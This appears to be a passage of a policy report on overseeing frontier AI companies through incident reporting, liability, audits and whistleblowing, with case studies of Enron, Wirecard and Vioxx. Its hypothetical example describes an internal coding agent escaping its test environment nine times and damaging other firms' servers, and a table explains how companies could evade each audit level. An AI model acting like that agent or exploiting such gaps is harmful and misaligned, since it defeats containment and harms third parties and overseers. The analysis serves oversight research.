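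| New claims per month, per 100,000 patient visits | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| New lawsuits per month, per 100,000 patient visits | 2.13 | 0.75 |
| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |

Total liability costs per visit also fell by about 59%. But malpractice claims were falling across Michigan during the later years, so some of the improvement would probably have happened anyway. Because the study had no comparison group, it cannot show how much. The university also insured itself and employed its own doctors, which made it easier to settle quickly.

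A later study in Massachusetts by Kachalia, Sands and colleagues (2018) compared trends at four hospitals that adopted a similar programme with trends at hospitals that did not. New claims and legal defence costs improved at some of the four, most other outcomes did not change significantly, and liability did not get worse at any of them. In a related study of how the programme handled cases from 2013 to 2015, Mello and colleagues (2017) found that 5% of the events led to a claim or lawsuit. About 9% qualified for compensation, with a median payment of $75,000.

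These studies counted claims and costs, not how often staff reported incidents, so they cannot show that openness increases reporting. But they cast doubt on the assumption that a company that admits a mistake will pay more. The hospitals had no immunity, and they offered to pay when they were at fault. An AI company might fare differently, because a hospital's mistake usually injures one patient, while a flaw in a popular model could give thousands of people grounds to sue.

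### When lawsuits produce more reports

Lawsuits can also increase the number of reports, because people outside the company can file reports too. The FDA accepts reports of side effects from patients, doctors and lawyers as well as drug companies. Stobaugh, Deepak and Ehrenpreis (2013) studied reports that the acne drug isotretinoin had caused inflammatory bowel disease, at a time when many patients were suing its manufacturer. Lawyers filed 1,944 (88%) of the 2,214 reports from 2003 to 2011, compared with 3.6% of reports for all drugs.

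Without the lawyers' reports, there would have been 270, so litigation made the problem look about eight times as large. Some of the patients the lawyers reported may have been harmed and may not have come forward otherwise. But most later studies comparing people who took the drug with people who did not found no increase in the disease.

Reports about AI could become distorted in the same way. If publicity about a lawsuit led thousands of users to report that a chatbot had encouraged delusions, a regulator could not tell from the total whether the chatbot had become more dangerous. The regulator would also need to know who filed each report and how many people used the product. Liability could therefore produce a surge of reports from users, who mostly do not know what caused the incidents. It could also leave the regulator with too few reports from developers, who know the causes.

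### What this means for AI companies

Nobody has measured how much liability reduces reporting by AI companies. The best evidence is the experience of people who have asked them for reports. Sean McGregor founded the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and hoped that companies would contribute to it. They mostly have not, which he attributes in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) to the fact that plaintiffs could obtain a written record of harm. Many companies instead collect complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes without using the word "harm".

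McGregor advises companies to have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without increasing liability. This could make products safer, but it could also hide what the company knew from the people it injured. He advises governments to start with security incidents, because they already have systems for sharing those and companies object less to sharing them.

Under the EU's Code of Practice, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, so a regulator cannot treat the report itself as a confession. This assurance does not stop the regulator from using the facts in the report, or a court from ordering the company to disclose it. LawAI suggests going further, with a safe harbour like aviation's that protects companies from sanctions for incidents they report. In a milder version, the AI Office would presume that companies that report all their incidents are acting in good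 faith, and would rely more on monitoring them than on punishing them.

Bond's objection is stronger for AI companies. A pilot who escapes a fine still has a strong reason to avoid a crash, because the pilot is on the plane. An AI company's managers may be far from the people their model harms, so their caution depends more on the threat of paying for that harm. If reporting an incident gave a company full immunity, it could release a risky model and avoid paying for the damage by reporting it.

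Protecting reports from liability is easier to justify for near misses, because there is no victim to compensate. Wei and Heim find broad agreement that nobody should be punished for reporting their own near misses. In one hospital study they cite, 82% of reported incidents harmed nobody. Governments could therefore protect most reports without reducing what companies owe to victims. The US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) does this by excluding accidents from its protections.

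### Three ways to get companies to report

Suppose an incident would cost a developer $100 million in damages and fines if someone held it responsible. If it reports the incident, there is a 60% chance that it will have to pay, so reporting costs it $60 million on average. If it conceals the incident, there is a 20% chance that the truth comes out and it has to pay, so concealment costs only $20 million. The developer saves money by staying silent. A government could change this in three ways:

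| Rule | Average cost of reporting | Average cost of concealing | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special rule | $60 million | $20 million | Conceal |
| Nobody can use the report in court, which cuts the chance of paying to 30% | $30 million | $20 million | Conceal |
| A prompt report cuts the bill to $30 million | $18 million | $20 million | Report |
| Concealment adds a $250 million penalty if discovered | $60 million | $70 million | Report |

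A federal statute, *Reports not evidence in civil actions for damages*, gives railways immunity for the report alone. Nobody can use a railway's own accident report in a suit for damages over the accident. Victims can still sue with other evidence, so the railway keeps a reason to be careful. But victims may learn from the report that an incident happened and where to look for evidence, which is why the developer in the example still prefers to conceal the incident. The rule also works badly if the report is the only good record. An AI company would need to keep its logs and test results, and a court would need the power to order their disclosure.

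Reduced penalties give the developer a stronger reason to report and weaken deterrence only slightly. Without the discount, the developer would conceal the incident and expect to pay $20 million, and with it the developer expects to pay $18 million. But if most of the $100 million is compensation, the discount comes largely from victims. If the government waives only its own fines, the discount may be too small to matter. Waiving SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million, for example, would hardly influence a company that feared a $100 million lawsuit.

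Heavier penalties for concealment avoid this problem and make incidents more expensive for the company, which gives it more reason to prevent them. Under American law, for example, anyone who knowingly hides part of a crashed aircraft without authority can go to prison for up to ten years. Some evidence also suggests that compulsory reports to an enforcer can reduce harm. Kesari (2023), cited by Wei and Heim, found that consumer complaints of identity theft fell by about 10% when states required companies to report data breaches to the attorney general. In states that had exempted encrypted data, companies did not report breaches even when thieves had also stolen the key.

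In the example, the penalty for concealment has to exceed $200 million to make reporting cheaper than concealment. SB 53's $1 million penalty is far too low, while the EU's maximum of 3% of revenue would be enough for a company with $10 billion in revenue. A large penalty could also encourage a company not to look for incidents, which strengthens the case for LawAI's proposed duty to detect them.

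The penalty can be much smaller if concealment is more likely to be discovered. If whistleblowers and auditors raised the chance of discovery from 20% to 40%, a penalty above $50 million would be enough. If the chance fell to 10%, for instance because employees feared retaliation and auditors saw only what the company showed them, the penalty would have to exceed $500 million.

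## Evidence that firms can meet each requirement while safety stays cosmetic

Penalties for concealing incidents work only if outsiders can tell a careful company from one that merely looks careful. Since the 1970s, sociologists have studied why this is hard. Most of their evidence comes from schools, employers and factories, so it applies to AI companies only by analogy.

### Why organisations adopt rules they don't use

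The sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued that organisations create departments, rules and programmes partly because outsiders expect them. These structures make an organisation look legitimate, which helps it raise money and avoid blame, whether or not they improve its work. For example, no-smoking signs help protect a company from a charge of negligence even if nobody enforces them. Economic analyses can likewise reassure a company's investors even if no one reads them.

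Cosmetic compliance is easiest where results are hard to judge. A government can inspect a car and find that it is unsafe, but it cannot judge a school by inspecting its leavers in the same way. People therefore judge the school by its curriculum and its teachers' credentials, and rarely look at what happens in the classroom. Meyer and Rowan called this a "logic of confidence and good faith". Efforts to prevent AI catastrophes are also hard to judge, because a year without a catastrophe could mean that a developer was careful or that it was lucky.

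American courts and prosecutors often treat a company more leniently if it has an internal compliance programme, such as a code of conduct with training and a hotline. In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), the law professor Kimberly Krawiec argued that there was little evidence that these programmes reduced misconduct, and that many might be window dressing that earned companies public trust and lighter penalties. A programme is usually cheaper than changing how the company makes money, so a law that rewards the programme gives companies a reason to adopt one without making that change.

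A company's practices can depart from its policies without managers intending it. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through*, studied 17 multinational companies through 359 interviews with people inside and outside them. Companies under identical pressure departed from their policies in different ways, sometimes because managers chose to and sometimes through local decisions that nobody coordinated. In the second case, a whistleblower would have no deliberate deception to expose, and each manager could truthfully deny having misled anyone.

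A company can also follow its policy faithfully without achieving the policy's purpose. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argue that this gap between means and ends has become more common and more consequential than the gap between policy and practice, because outsiders now press organisations to do what their policies promise. When nobody can tell whether an activity works, organisations add staff to monitor it, reform it repeatedly, and often divert resources from their main goals. An AI developer might set up a committee to review safety tests and a team to prepare its papers, then reorganise both every year, without learning whether the tests predict how people will misuse the model.

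Stricter rules may not help. *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory* (Haack and Schoeneborn, 2014) discusses Frank Wijen's suggestion that environmental and social standards involve a trade-off between making companies comply and achieving what the standard is for. Uniform, detailed rules are easy to check, but they suit some companies' circumstances badly and leave little room to adapt. If every AI developer had to run the same 500 test questions, an auditor could quickly confirm that they had. But a developer whose model was dangerous in a way the questions didn't cover would have less time to study that danger.

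### When courts accept the structure as proof

Courts could in principle detect when safety is cosmetic, because they can question a company's managers and order it to hand over its records. Evidence from employment law suggests that they often don't try. *When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) analysed a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions in employment discrimination cases from 1965 to 1999. Over that period, judges became more likely to treat the mere presence of structures such as grievance procedures and anti-harassment policies as evidence that an employer had not discriminated. They did so most often when the plaintiff lacked clout, and when the legal theory required them to rule on features of the organisation that could not be observed directly.

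*When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) used the same data and found that employers were much more likely to win when judges relied on such structures without examining them. Some of this difference may be due to judges relying on the structures in cases the employer would have won anyway. Court opinions also leave out the many disputes that settle.

Edelman and her colleagues call the process "legal endogeneity", meaning that the organisations a law regulates help decide what counts as obeying it. Employers adopt a procedure, lawyers cite it as good practice, and judges come to treat it as evidence of compliance. More employers then have a reason to adopt it, even if it does little for their staff.

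The same could happen with AI audits, because the standard of care for frontier AI is still unsettled. Suppose that developers spend $5 million a year testing both their internal systems and their public products, because they fear a court would find them negligent if they did less. Several then buy a $500,000 audit that covers only the public products. When one of them is sued, its lawyers present the audit as what careful developers do, and a judge who cannot evaluate the tests accepts it. Other developers now have a legal reason to buy the $500,000 audit and none to spend $5 million on testing. The weak audit has lowered the standard of care, so audits and liability together produce less care than liability alone.

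Judge Hand's ruling on the tugs without radios allows a court to reject an inadequate industry practice, but the plaintiff still has to show what the company should have done instead. A state attorney general can more easily pay for experts to show this than an injured user can. Together with Edelman and colleagues' finding about clout, this suggests that weak audits would do the most damage in suits by individuals. The analogy with discrimination cases is imperfect because those often depend on an employer's motives, while a lawsuit over an AI system might depend on a test that an expert could repeat.

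### When companies keep their promises

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, tested what made facilities that had committed to police themselves more likely to follow through with better compliance. They used data from 1993 to 2003 on a sample of American industrial facilities, some of which had made this commitment. All were subject to the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution.

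Facilities were more likely to keep their promise to regulate themselves if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and if they had made the promise without an explicit threat of sanctions. This may be because facilities facing punishment sometimes make promises just to avoid it. Facilities with a poor compliance record were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace enforcement that deters violations.

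These results suggest that inspection and self-policing complement each other, since a promise to self-police is more reliable when somebody is checking. But neither the promises nor the inspections were assigned at random, so other differences between the facilities may explain part of the pattern.

An earlier paper by Toffel and Short studied a self-policing programme run by the Environmental Protection Agency. It found that facilities that joined had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and that regulators then scrutinised them less. According to Government Executive's *Assessing the New Regulatory Regime* (2008), the evidence for both effects was strong among facilities with clean records and absent among those with worse ones. The regulators therefore seem to have relaxed mainly where it was safe to do so. An AI regulator could not easily do the same, because frontier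 developers have short records that regulators have mostly not seen. If it relaxed scrutiny of every developer that published a safety framework, it would remove one of the conditions that make companies more likely to keep such promises.

### What AI companies promise

Twelve companies published safety frameworks after an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve for the research organisation SaferAI, using 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fell under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. On each criterion, a framework scored 0% if it did not mention the subject, 50% if it covered it moderately well and 100% if it met the highest possible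 standard. Other researchers might have scored some criteria differently, so two people reviewed every score for consistency, and the team published its reasoning for each.

Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, the Emirati company G42 at 24%, Meta at 21% and Google DeepMind at 20%. Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues deliberately chose a demanding benchmark for a young industry, so it is more telling to compare each company with what its competitors had already promised. A company that adopted the best existing commitment on every criterion would have scored 54%.

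The low scores on particular criteria show how a company could keep its promises and remain unsafe. No company scored above 10% for committing to look for unidentified kinds of risk, hard-to-measure work that Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts companies will neglect. All scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Several judged risk relative to their competitors, so all of them could lower their standards together. Many wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development. A company can skip such a step without breaking its promise, so an employee would have no breach to expose and California's Attorney General could not seek a penalty.

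Stelling and colleagues scored what companies had written, not what they did, so a company could score well by making detailed promises and ignoring them. xAI, for example, released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card (a document that describes a model and its test results), although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. The draft of that framework had also set specific limits on dangerous capabilities. Grok 4 exceeded the limits on cyberattack skills at release, and the final version of the framework, published that August, left the limits out.

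Other assessors have ranked the companies differently. SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, but AI Lab Watch, which also considered matters beyond the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI had helped G42 write the framework that came third, as its researchers disclosed.

The scores are now partly out of date because Anthropic published a third version of its policy in February 2026, after the assessment closed. The scores do not reflect that version, according to a revised text of the SaferAI paper.

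### What an audit can establish

An auditor can check whether a company follows its safety framework, or whether the framework is good enough. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, call these compliance reviews and adequacy reviews. They expect compliance reviews to make companies follow their frameworks more closely, partly because staff tend to perform better when they expect an audit. Some employees may also tell a reviewer about problems they have not raised with senior managers, although others may censor themselves.

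Homewood and colleagues describe three versions of a compliance review and call the least demanding one "minimalist". In this version, a large accounting firm compares documents such as public statements and organisation charts with the framework, and the review never delays a release. The company chooses when to hold the review and tells the public only that it took place. A company could therefore truthfully announce a review while telling outsiders almost nothing about its safety work. In the most comprehensive version, specialists also examine the company's technical systems every year, and the company delays some releases until it complies in key areas. Homewood and colleagues warn that an inaccurate review could create a false sense of security.

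The four AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues propose are meant to tell outsiders how much an audit's conclusion is worth. Each level leaves the auditors relying on different assumptions:

| Level | Time and access | What auditors can detect | What they still assume | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; use of one system, some documents and interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in documents | The company's statements are true | $300,000 to $600,000 |
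| 2. Moderate | Months; partial access to the workings of several systems, records of decisions and past incidents, wider interviews | Sloppy practice; cherry-picked test results | The parts they sample are typical, and nobody is actively deceiving them | $1 million or more |
| 3. High | Years; full access to all models, continuous monitoring | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
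| 4. Very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Nobody has invented a completely new way to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026, the best audits in use were at level 1. An auditor at that level might spend three weeks testing a model and report finding no evidence that it could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. That finding would be useful, but it would cover only one system and the tests the auditor had time to run. It would not show whether the company had other, more dangerous systems, or whether staff followed its documented procedures. Brundage and colleagues thought level 2 could be ready by mid-2026, and levels 3 and 4 possibly during 2027, if companies and funders invested enough.

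Only a level 4 audit rules out serious deception, because at every lower level a dishonest company can exploit something the auditors take for granted. It can make a false statement at level 1, keep its worst system out of the sample at level 2, and tamper with the monitoring at level 3. At level 4, the strongest form of audit, auditors test the monitoring itself, and several teams work independently without shared tools. The audit also includes a whistleblower channel, with rewards for people who reveal undeclared computing power.

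An honest company can also mislead its auditors. Brundage and colleagues describe "portfolio blindness", in which auditors correctly find that a well-known product is safe but miss a riskier system elsewhere in the company. An audit can also go out of date within days if engineers give the model a new tool or relax a filter. Even a level 4 audit does not establish whether the best available safety methods are good enough. If they are not, auditors could correctly certify that a company had hidden nothing and kept every promise, even though its models were still dangerous.

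### A worked example: one company and four levers

This example is a hypothetical analysis of how incident reporting, whistleblowing, liability and audits could fail together. A company sells a chatbot, but its most capable system is a coding agent that only its own engineers use. The agent can access the company's servers and the internet.

An auditor spends three weeks on a level 1 audit of a company's chatbot and finds no serious problem. The company's safety framework requires outside tests only for public products. For internal systems, the company promises reviews "as appropriate", and it conducts them in a short annual meeting.

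During the year, the agent gets out of its test environment nine times. Twice it enters other firms' servers and damages files, but nobody is injured and the losses are far below $1 billion. The company's lawyers conclude that none of the incidents meets California's definition of a critical safety incident. (OpenAI also had to decide which of its 2026 incidents to report.)

Four engineers use the internal hotline to complain about the agent. The legal department investigates, finds that everyone followed the framework, and closes the complaints.

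The company also has $500 million of liability insurance. Suppose the agent has a 1% chance each year of causing $400 million of damage, which is an average loss of $4 million a year. Better containment would remove the risk for $3 million a year, so an uninsured company would pay for it. But this company's insurer bases the premium on revenue and a questionnaire, so better containment would not lower the premium, and the company would save nothing by paying for it.

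The company has passed an audit, met its reporting duty, answered every complaint and made sure that it can compensate victims, but the agent is as dangerous as it was at the start of the year. Someone who compared the right pieces of evidence could find this out:

| Comparison | Does it expose the problem? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Internal incident log and scope of the audit | Yes | All nine escapes involved a system that the auditor never tested |
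| Staff accounts and public claims | Yes | Engineers know that "independently audited" applies only to the chatbot |
| Other firms' server records and the company's log | Yes | The firms' own records show how serious the intrusions were |
| Audit report and safety framework | No | Both require outside tests only for the chatbot |
| Insurance questionnaire and audit report | No | The company answered the questionnaire using the audit |
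| Hotline summary and official incident reports | No | The same lawyers decided what counted as a problem in both |

The documents in the last three comparisons agree with one another because they all come from the company, but their agreement could still reassure a regulator.

The incident log is also a company record, but it is useful here because engineers wrote it to fix the agent, before any lawyer had to decide what to tell outsiders. If the engineers had described the escapes as "network errors", or had stopped keeping the log, an investigator would learn nothing from comparing it with the audit and would need testimony from the engineers or records from the firms whose servers the agent entered.

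Someone also has to see both pieces of evidence. A level 1 auditor would probably not see the incident log, but a level 2 auditor would receive information about past incidents and could ask why nobody had tested the agent. California does not require companies to report these incidents, so its officials would probably depend on a tip. SB 53 would give an engineer outside the company's risk team little protection for reporting a danger that broke no rule. But if the company had claimed that outsiders had audited its most capable system, the engineer might be able to report that claim as a false statement about catastrophic risk, which is unlawful. A well-advised company would avoid this by claiming only that outsiders had audited its products, which is true.

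None of these comparisons would help if the company had tested the agent thoroughly with a method everyone wrongly believed was reliable. Outsiders would discover the problem only if they tested the agent in a different way or an accident exposed it.

### Whether cosmetic beginnings can become real

A common counterargument is that a company that starts by pretending to care about safety may come to care about it. To look convincing, it has to hire people who know about safety, and many of them will want to do the job properly. András Tilcsik's *From Ritual to Reality* (2010) describes a similar case in a government agency in a post-communist country. The agency adopted a formal policy that it did not follow, and hired people with the expertise to keep up appearances. The new staff believed in the policy and eventually put it into practice.

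A published promise also lets outsiders hold the company to it. Short and Toffel's results suggest that companies are more likely to keep such promises when regulators watch them closely. In AI, Brundage and colleagues report that British and American government testers found safety problems in models before release, and that the developers then fixed them. This is evidence that outside testing can change a product, although the developers had agreed to the tests and may have been among the more careful ones.

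Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their frameworks over time without clearly explaining why, and xAI dropped its specific limits between the draft and final versions of its framework. A developer can also dismiss the safety staff it hired or leave them out of important decisions. Gradual improvement may come too late anyway, because a company's culture can take years to change and developers release more capable models every few months.

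The facilities with the worst records were the least likely to keep their promises, even though they had the most room to improve. If AI companies behave the same way, a regulator that waits for cosmetic safety to become real will see the most progress at the companies that already had the best records.

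## Four cases of layered oversight in finance and pharmaceuticals

The company with the escaping coding agent is hypothetical, but real companies have satisfied several overseers at once while committing fraud or selling a dangerous product. Four well-documented cases, none involving AI, are Enron and Wirecard in finance, and the painkiller Vioxx and the drug company Ranbaxy in pharmaceuticals. Investigators later worked out who had known what and when, which the large statistical studies mostly cannot show.

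### Enron

Enron, a Houston energy trader, was the seventh-largest company in the United States shortly before it went bankrupt in December 2001. It had made its profits look larger and its debts smaller than they were, partly by trading with partnerships run by its chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow.

American law put companies like Enron under three layers of oversight, according to the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Financial Oversight of Enron* (2002). The board of directors supervised the managers, the audit firm Arthur Andersen checked the accounts, and the SEC oversaw the whole system. But the SEC did no audits itself and relied entirely on private auditors to ensure that companies followed the accounting rules.

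The most damaging deals, known as the Raptors, worked like an insurance policy that Enron sold to itself. Enron owned investments that were losing value. To avoid reporting the losses, it signed contracts with four new entities that promised to cover them. But these entities owned little except claims on Enron's own shares, so they could not pay if Enron's share price fell too. In about a year, Enron used them to keep almost $1 billion of losses out of its accounts.

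Enron's directors knew a good deal about the company's accounting risks. A U.S. Senate subcommittee found that members of the board's audit committee heard in February 1999 that Enron's accounting practices "push limits". In 2000 the board approved the Raptors after a presentation that listed "accounting scrutiny" as a risk. Managers assured the directors that Andersen had examined and approved the deals. The directors later said that managers had concealed important facts from them.

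Andersen's partners privately described some of Enron's business as "form over substance transactions", but the firm still gave Enron clean audits. Andersen had also helped design the Raptors, so it was auditing its own work. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. The Senate committee's staff thought such large consulting fees must have created a serious conflict of interest, but did not claim to know that the fees had caused the failure.

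The SEC knew the least. It aimed to review each company's annual report every three years. It finished reviewing Enron's 1997 report in February 1999, so Enron was not due for another review until 2002. A closer look at the report for 2000 might have raised questions, because Enron mentioned some of its deals with Fastow's partnership in an obscure footnote. But Enron hid much of the fraud in separate entities and inflated valuations, and nobody could have detected that part of the fraud just by reading the report.

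In August 2001, Enron vice president Sherron Watkins warned the chairman, Kenneth Lay, that the company might collapse "in a wave of accounting scandals". She urged him not to let Andersen or Enron's law firm, Vinson & Elkins, investigate, because both had conflicts of interest. The law firm investigated anyway with Andersen's help, according to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *The Financial Collapse of Enron* (2002). Her warning was therefore handled by people who had worked on the deals.

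Watkins also described the problem to an Andersen partner who did not work on Enron's accounts. In September, Andersen withdrew its support for Enron's accounting for the Raptors. In October, Enron announced a $710 million charge against its earnings and a $1.2 billion cut in shareholders' equity. Newspapers reported the losses and Fastow's partnerships, investors sold their shares, and Enron was bankrupt within seven weeks. Watkins may have prompted Andersen to reconsider the accounting, but the Senate investigators established only the order of events. The Raptors were also running out of assets by then, so Enron might soon have had to admit the losses anyway.

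A committee of Enron's directors then concluded that the company's auditor, Andersen, had failed in its professional duties, and Andersen called the report an attempt to shift the blame, according to CNN Money's *Enron scathed in report* (2002). In June 2002, a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice after it had shredded Enron documents, and the firm stopped auditing that August, according to the Congressional Research Service (2002). The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. Shareholders eventually recovered about $7.2 billion through lawsuits, mostly from banks that had helped Enron with its deals.

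### How the Sarbanes-Oxley Act joined the layers

Congress responded in July 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the Congressional Research Service (2003) described as perhaps the most far-reaching change to American securities law since the 1930s. Several of its provisions connect audits, whistleblowing and liability:

- A new oversight board inspects the firms that audit public companies, and can fine or suspend them.
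- Audit firms may not sell many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and the partner in charge of an audit must hand over to someone else after five years.
- Independent directors on the audit committee hire the auditor. They must also give employees a confidential way to raise concerns about the accounts.
- A public company may not punish employees for reporting suspected securities fraud to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress.
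- The chief executive and chief financial officer must personally certify the accounts. They must also certify that they have told the auditor and the audit committee about any significant weakness in the company's financial controls, and about any fraud by managers.

Suppose an accountant discovers that her company has booked sales to customers that do not exist. She can tell the audit committee, which can instruct the auditor to investigate. The committee can also ask the chief executive about the sales, which makes any later claim of ignorance implausible. An executive who knowingly certifies a false report can go to prison for up to 10 years, or up to 20 if the offence is wilful. The accountant's tip is more useful because an executive has to certify the report, and the chance that she will speak up makes it riskier to certify a false one.

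Under these rules, Watkins could have gone to independent directors instead of the chairman. That might not have been enough, since Enron's audit committee had known about the risky accounting for more than two years. The Act also requires the SEC to review every listed company at least once every three years, but the SEC already had that goal when Enron collapsed. The ban on consulting would have made more difference, because it would have removed one of Andersen's main reasons to keep Enron's managers happy. Auditors exposed a larger share of known frauds after the Act, although Dyck and colleagues could not tell which change was responsible.

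### Wirecard

Wirecard was a German company that processed card payments. The accounting firm EY audited it, and two outside bodies supervised its financial reports. The Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel, a private body, examined companies' accounts first. The financial regulator, BaFin, could take over an examination if it had substantial doubts about the panel's handling of it.

Wirecard said that partner companies processed payments for its customers in countries where it had no licence, and that much of the money it earned this way sat in trust accounts. The *Financial Times* began to question Wirecard's accounting in 2015. In 2016, a whistleblower told the panel about apparent inconsistencies in the partner business. The panel was already examining Wirecard's 2014 accounts, but it found nothing wrong. When BaFin asked the panel about a critical magazine article in February 2017,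 the panel replied that it had already considered the newspaper's allegations and had no sign that the accounts were incorrect.

After Wirecard collapsed, the EU's securities regulator, ESMA, reviewed these events in its *Fast Track Peer Review on the Application of the Guidelines* (2020). The review criticises the panel for not investigating the allegations more thoroughly and sceptically. It also explains why the panel and BaFin did not correct each other. Confidentiality rules limited what they could share, and BaFin received too little detail to judge whether it should take over. The two also had different ideas of who was responsible for investigating possible fraud.

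In January 2019, the *Financial Times* reported that a Wirecard executive in Singapore was suspected of using forged and backdated contracts. A whistleblower had given the paper documents, including a preliminary report by a law firm investigating the Singapore business. BaFin asked the panel to examine Wirecard's latest accounts, but it also acted against the company's critics. It opened an investigation into market manipulation and, for two months, banned investors from short selling Wirecard's shares (betting that the price would fall). On 10 April, it filed a criminal complaint against several market participants and two journalists. Fifteen days later, Wirecard published its 2018 accounts with a clean audit opinion from EY.

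BaFin had some reason to suspect short sellers, who can profit from false rumours as well as true ones. ESMA had supported the ban, and its later review concentrated on financial reporting instead of short selling. But investigating the people who doubted Wirecard's revenues could not establish whether those revenues were real. ESMA also found that some members of BaFin's market abuse team had traded Wirecard securities, and that BaFin did not know which shares its employees owned.

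That October, the *Financial Times* named 34 customers whose payments a partner in Dubai had supposedly processed. Eight had gone out of business before the payments took place, and 15 said they had never heard of the partner. Wirecard's supervisory board hired KPMG, one of EY's main competitors, to do a special audit. The panel then decided to wait for KPMG's results before finishing its own examination.

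KPMG applied a stricter test than an annual auditor would by trying to trace the payments back to the original customers. For the annual audits, Wirecard had relied on contracts, account statements, and letters in which the partners and trustees confirmed how much money they owed or held. KPMG could not get the transaction data for 2016 to 2018, the partners' contracts with those customers, or bank statements for the trust accounts. Wirecard handed over some documents months late, and almost all were electronic copies that KPMG could not authenticate. KPMG's *Report Concerning the Independent Special Investigation* (2020) concluded that KPMG could not determine whether the revenues existed.

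Wirecard (2020) announced on 28 April that KPMG had found no "incriminating evidence" of forged accounts. The company also said in *Key aspects of the KPMG report on the independent special review* (2020) that it had proved the revenues to the standard of an ordinary annual audit. According to PYMNTS, EY had warned Wirecard that the special audit could lead people to the wrong conclusions.

KPMG did not prove fraud, but it showed which evidence was missing. It had seen letters to EY, dated March 2020, in which two banks appeared to confirm that they held Wirecard's money. KPMG would not rely on the letters until the banks' own offices had confirmed the balances directly, which the pandemic had delayed. On 16 June, EY told Wirecard that the banks had described the confirmations of €1.9 billion as forgeries. Wirecard filed for insolvency nine days later. KPMG's refusal to accept the letters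 may have led EY to check them, but EY might have done so anyway.

Wirecard told KPMG that its internal whistleblower channel had received no relevant reports during the special audit, which lasted about six months. Over the same period, people sent information directly to KPMG, some anonymously.

A 2021 German reform law ended the panel's role and gave BaFin sole responsibility for examining accounts, with stronger powers to demand information. It also restricted share trading by BaFin's staff, required companies to change auditors at least every ten years, and increased the damages that auditors can owe for negligence. In 2023, the German audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and certain others.

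### Vioxx

Merck began selling the arthritis drug Vioxx in the United States in 1999. Three layers were supposed to reveal any dangers: Merck's clinical trials, the FDA's review of them, and reports of side effects from doctors and patients once the drug was on sale. The reports were a poor way to find out whether Vioxx caused heart attacks. Many older people with arthritis have heart attacks anyway, so a doctor who sees one patient cannot tell whether the drug was responsible.

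The first strong warning came in 2000 from a trial of about 8,000 patients. About 0.4% of those taking Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck suggested that naproxen had protected patients' hearts, not that Vioxx had harmed them. The trial could not show which drug explained the difference, because nobody took a placebo. The FDA added information about the risk to the drug's label in 2002, but Vioxx stayed on the market.

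David Graham, a safety scientist who had worked at the FDA for 20 years, looked for evidence outside Merck's trials. He and his colleagues studied the records of 1.39 million patients of the health provider Kaiser Permanente, 26,748 of whom had taken Vioxx. High doses were associated with triple the risk of heart attacks and sudden cardiac death, as KFF Health News' *FDA Silenced Expert on Safety Warnings for Vioxx, Sen. Grassley Says* reports. This didn't prove that Vioxx caused the harm, because patients on high doses may have been sicker to begin with. Senator Charles Grassley alleged that FDA officials had silenced Graham several weeks before Merck withdrew the drug.

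Meanwhile, Merck was testing whether Vioxx could prevent colon growths in about 2,600 patients, half of whom took a placebo. Forty-six patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, strokes or similar events, compared with 26 on the placebo, so the drug roughly doubled the risk. The outside committee monitoring safety recommended stopping the trial. Merck withdrew Vioxx on 30 September 2004 (Grassley, 2004, *Opening Statement of U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley of Iowa*).

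Graham told the Senate in November 2004 that Vioxx might have caused up to 160,000 heart attacks and strokes. FDA officials defended their record at the same hearing, according to HealthDay's *FDA, Drug Industry Under Fire on Safety* (2004). In *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH* (2004), Graham also objected that the officials who approved a drug later decided whether to act against it. These officials therefore had a reason not to admit a mistake, much as Andersen did when it audited deals it had helped to design. FDA managers had also anonymously phoned a group that protects whistleblowers to try to discredit Graham, according to a *Washington Post* article summarised in California Healthline's *FDA Researcher Who Raised Concerns About Vioxx, Other Medications Feared Losing Job*.

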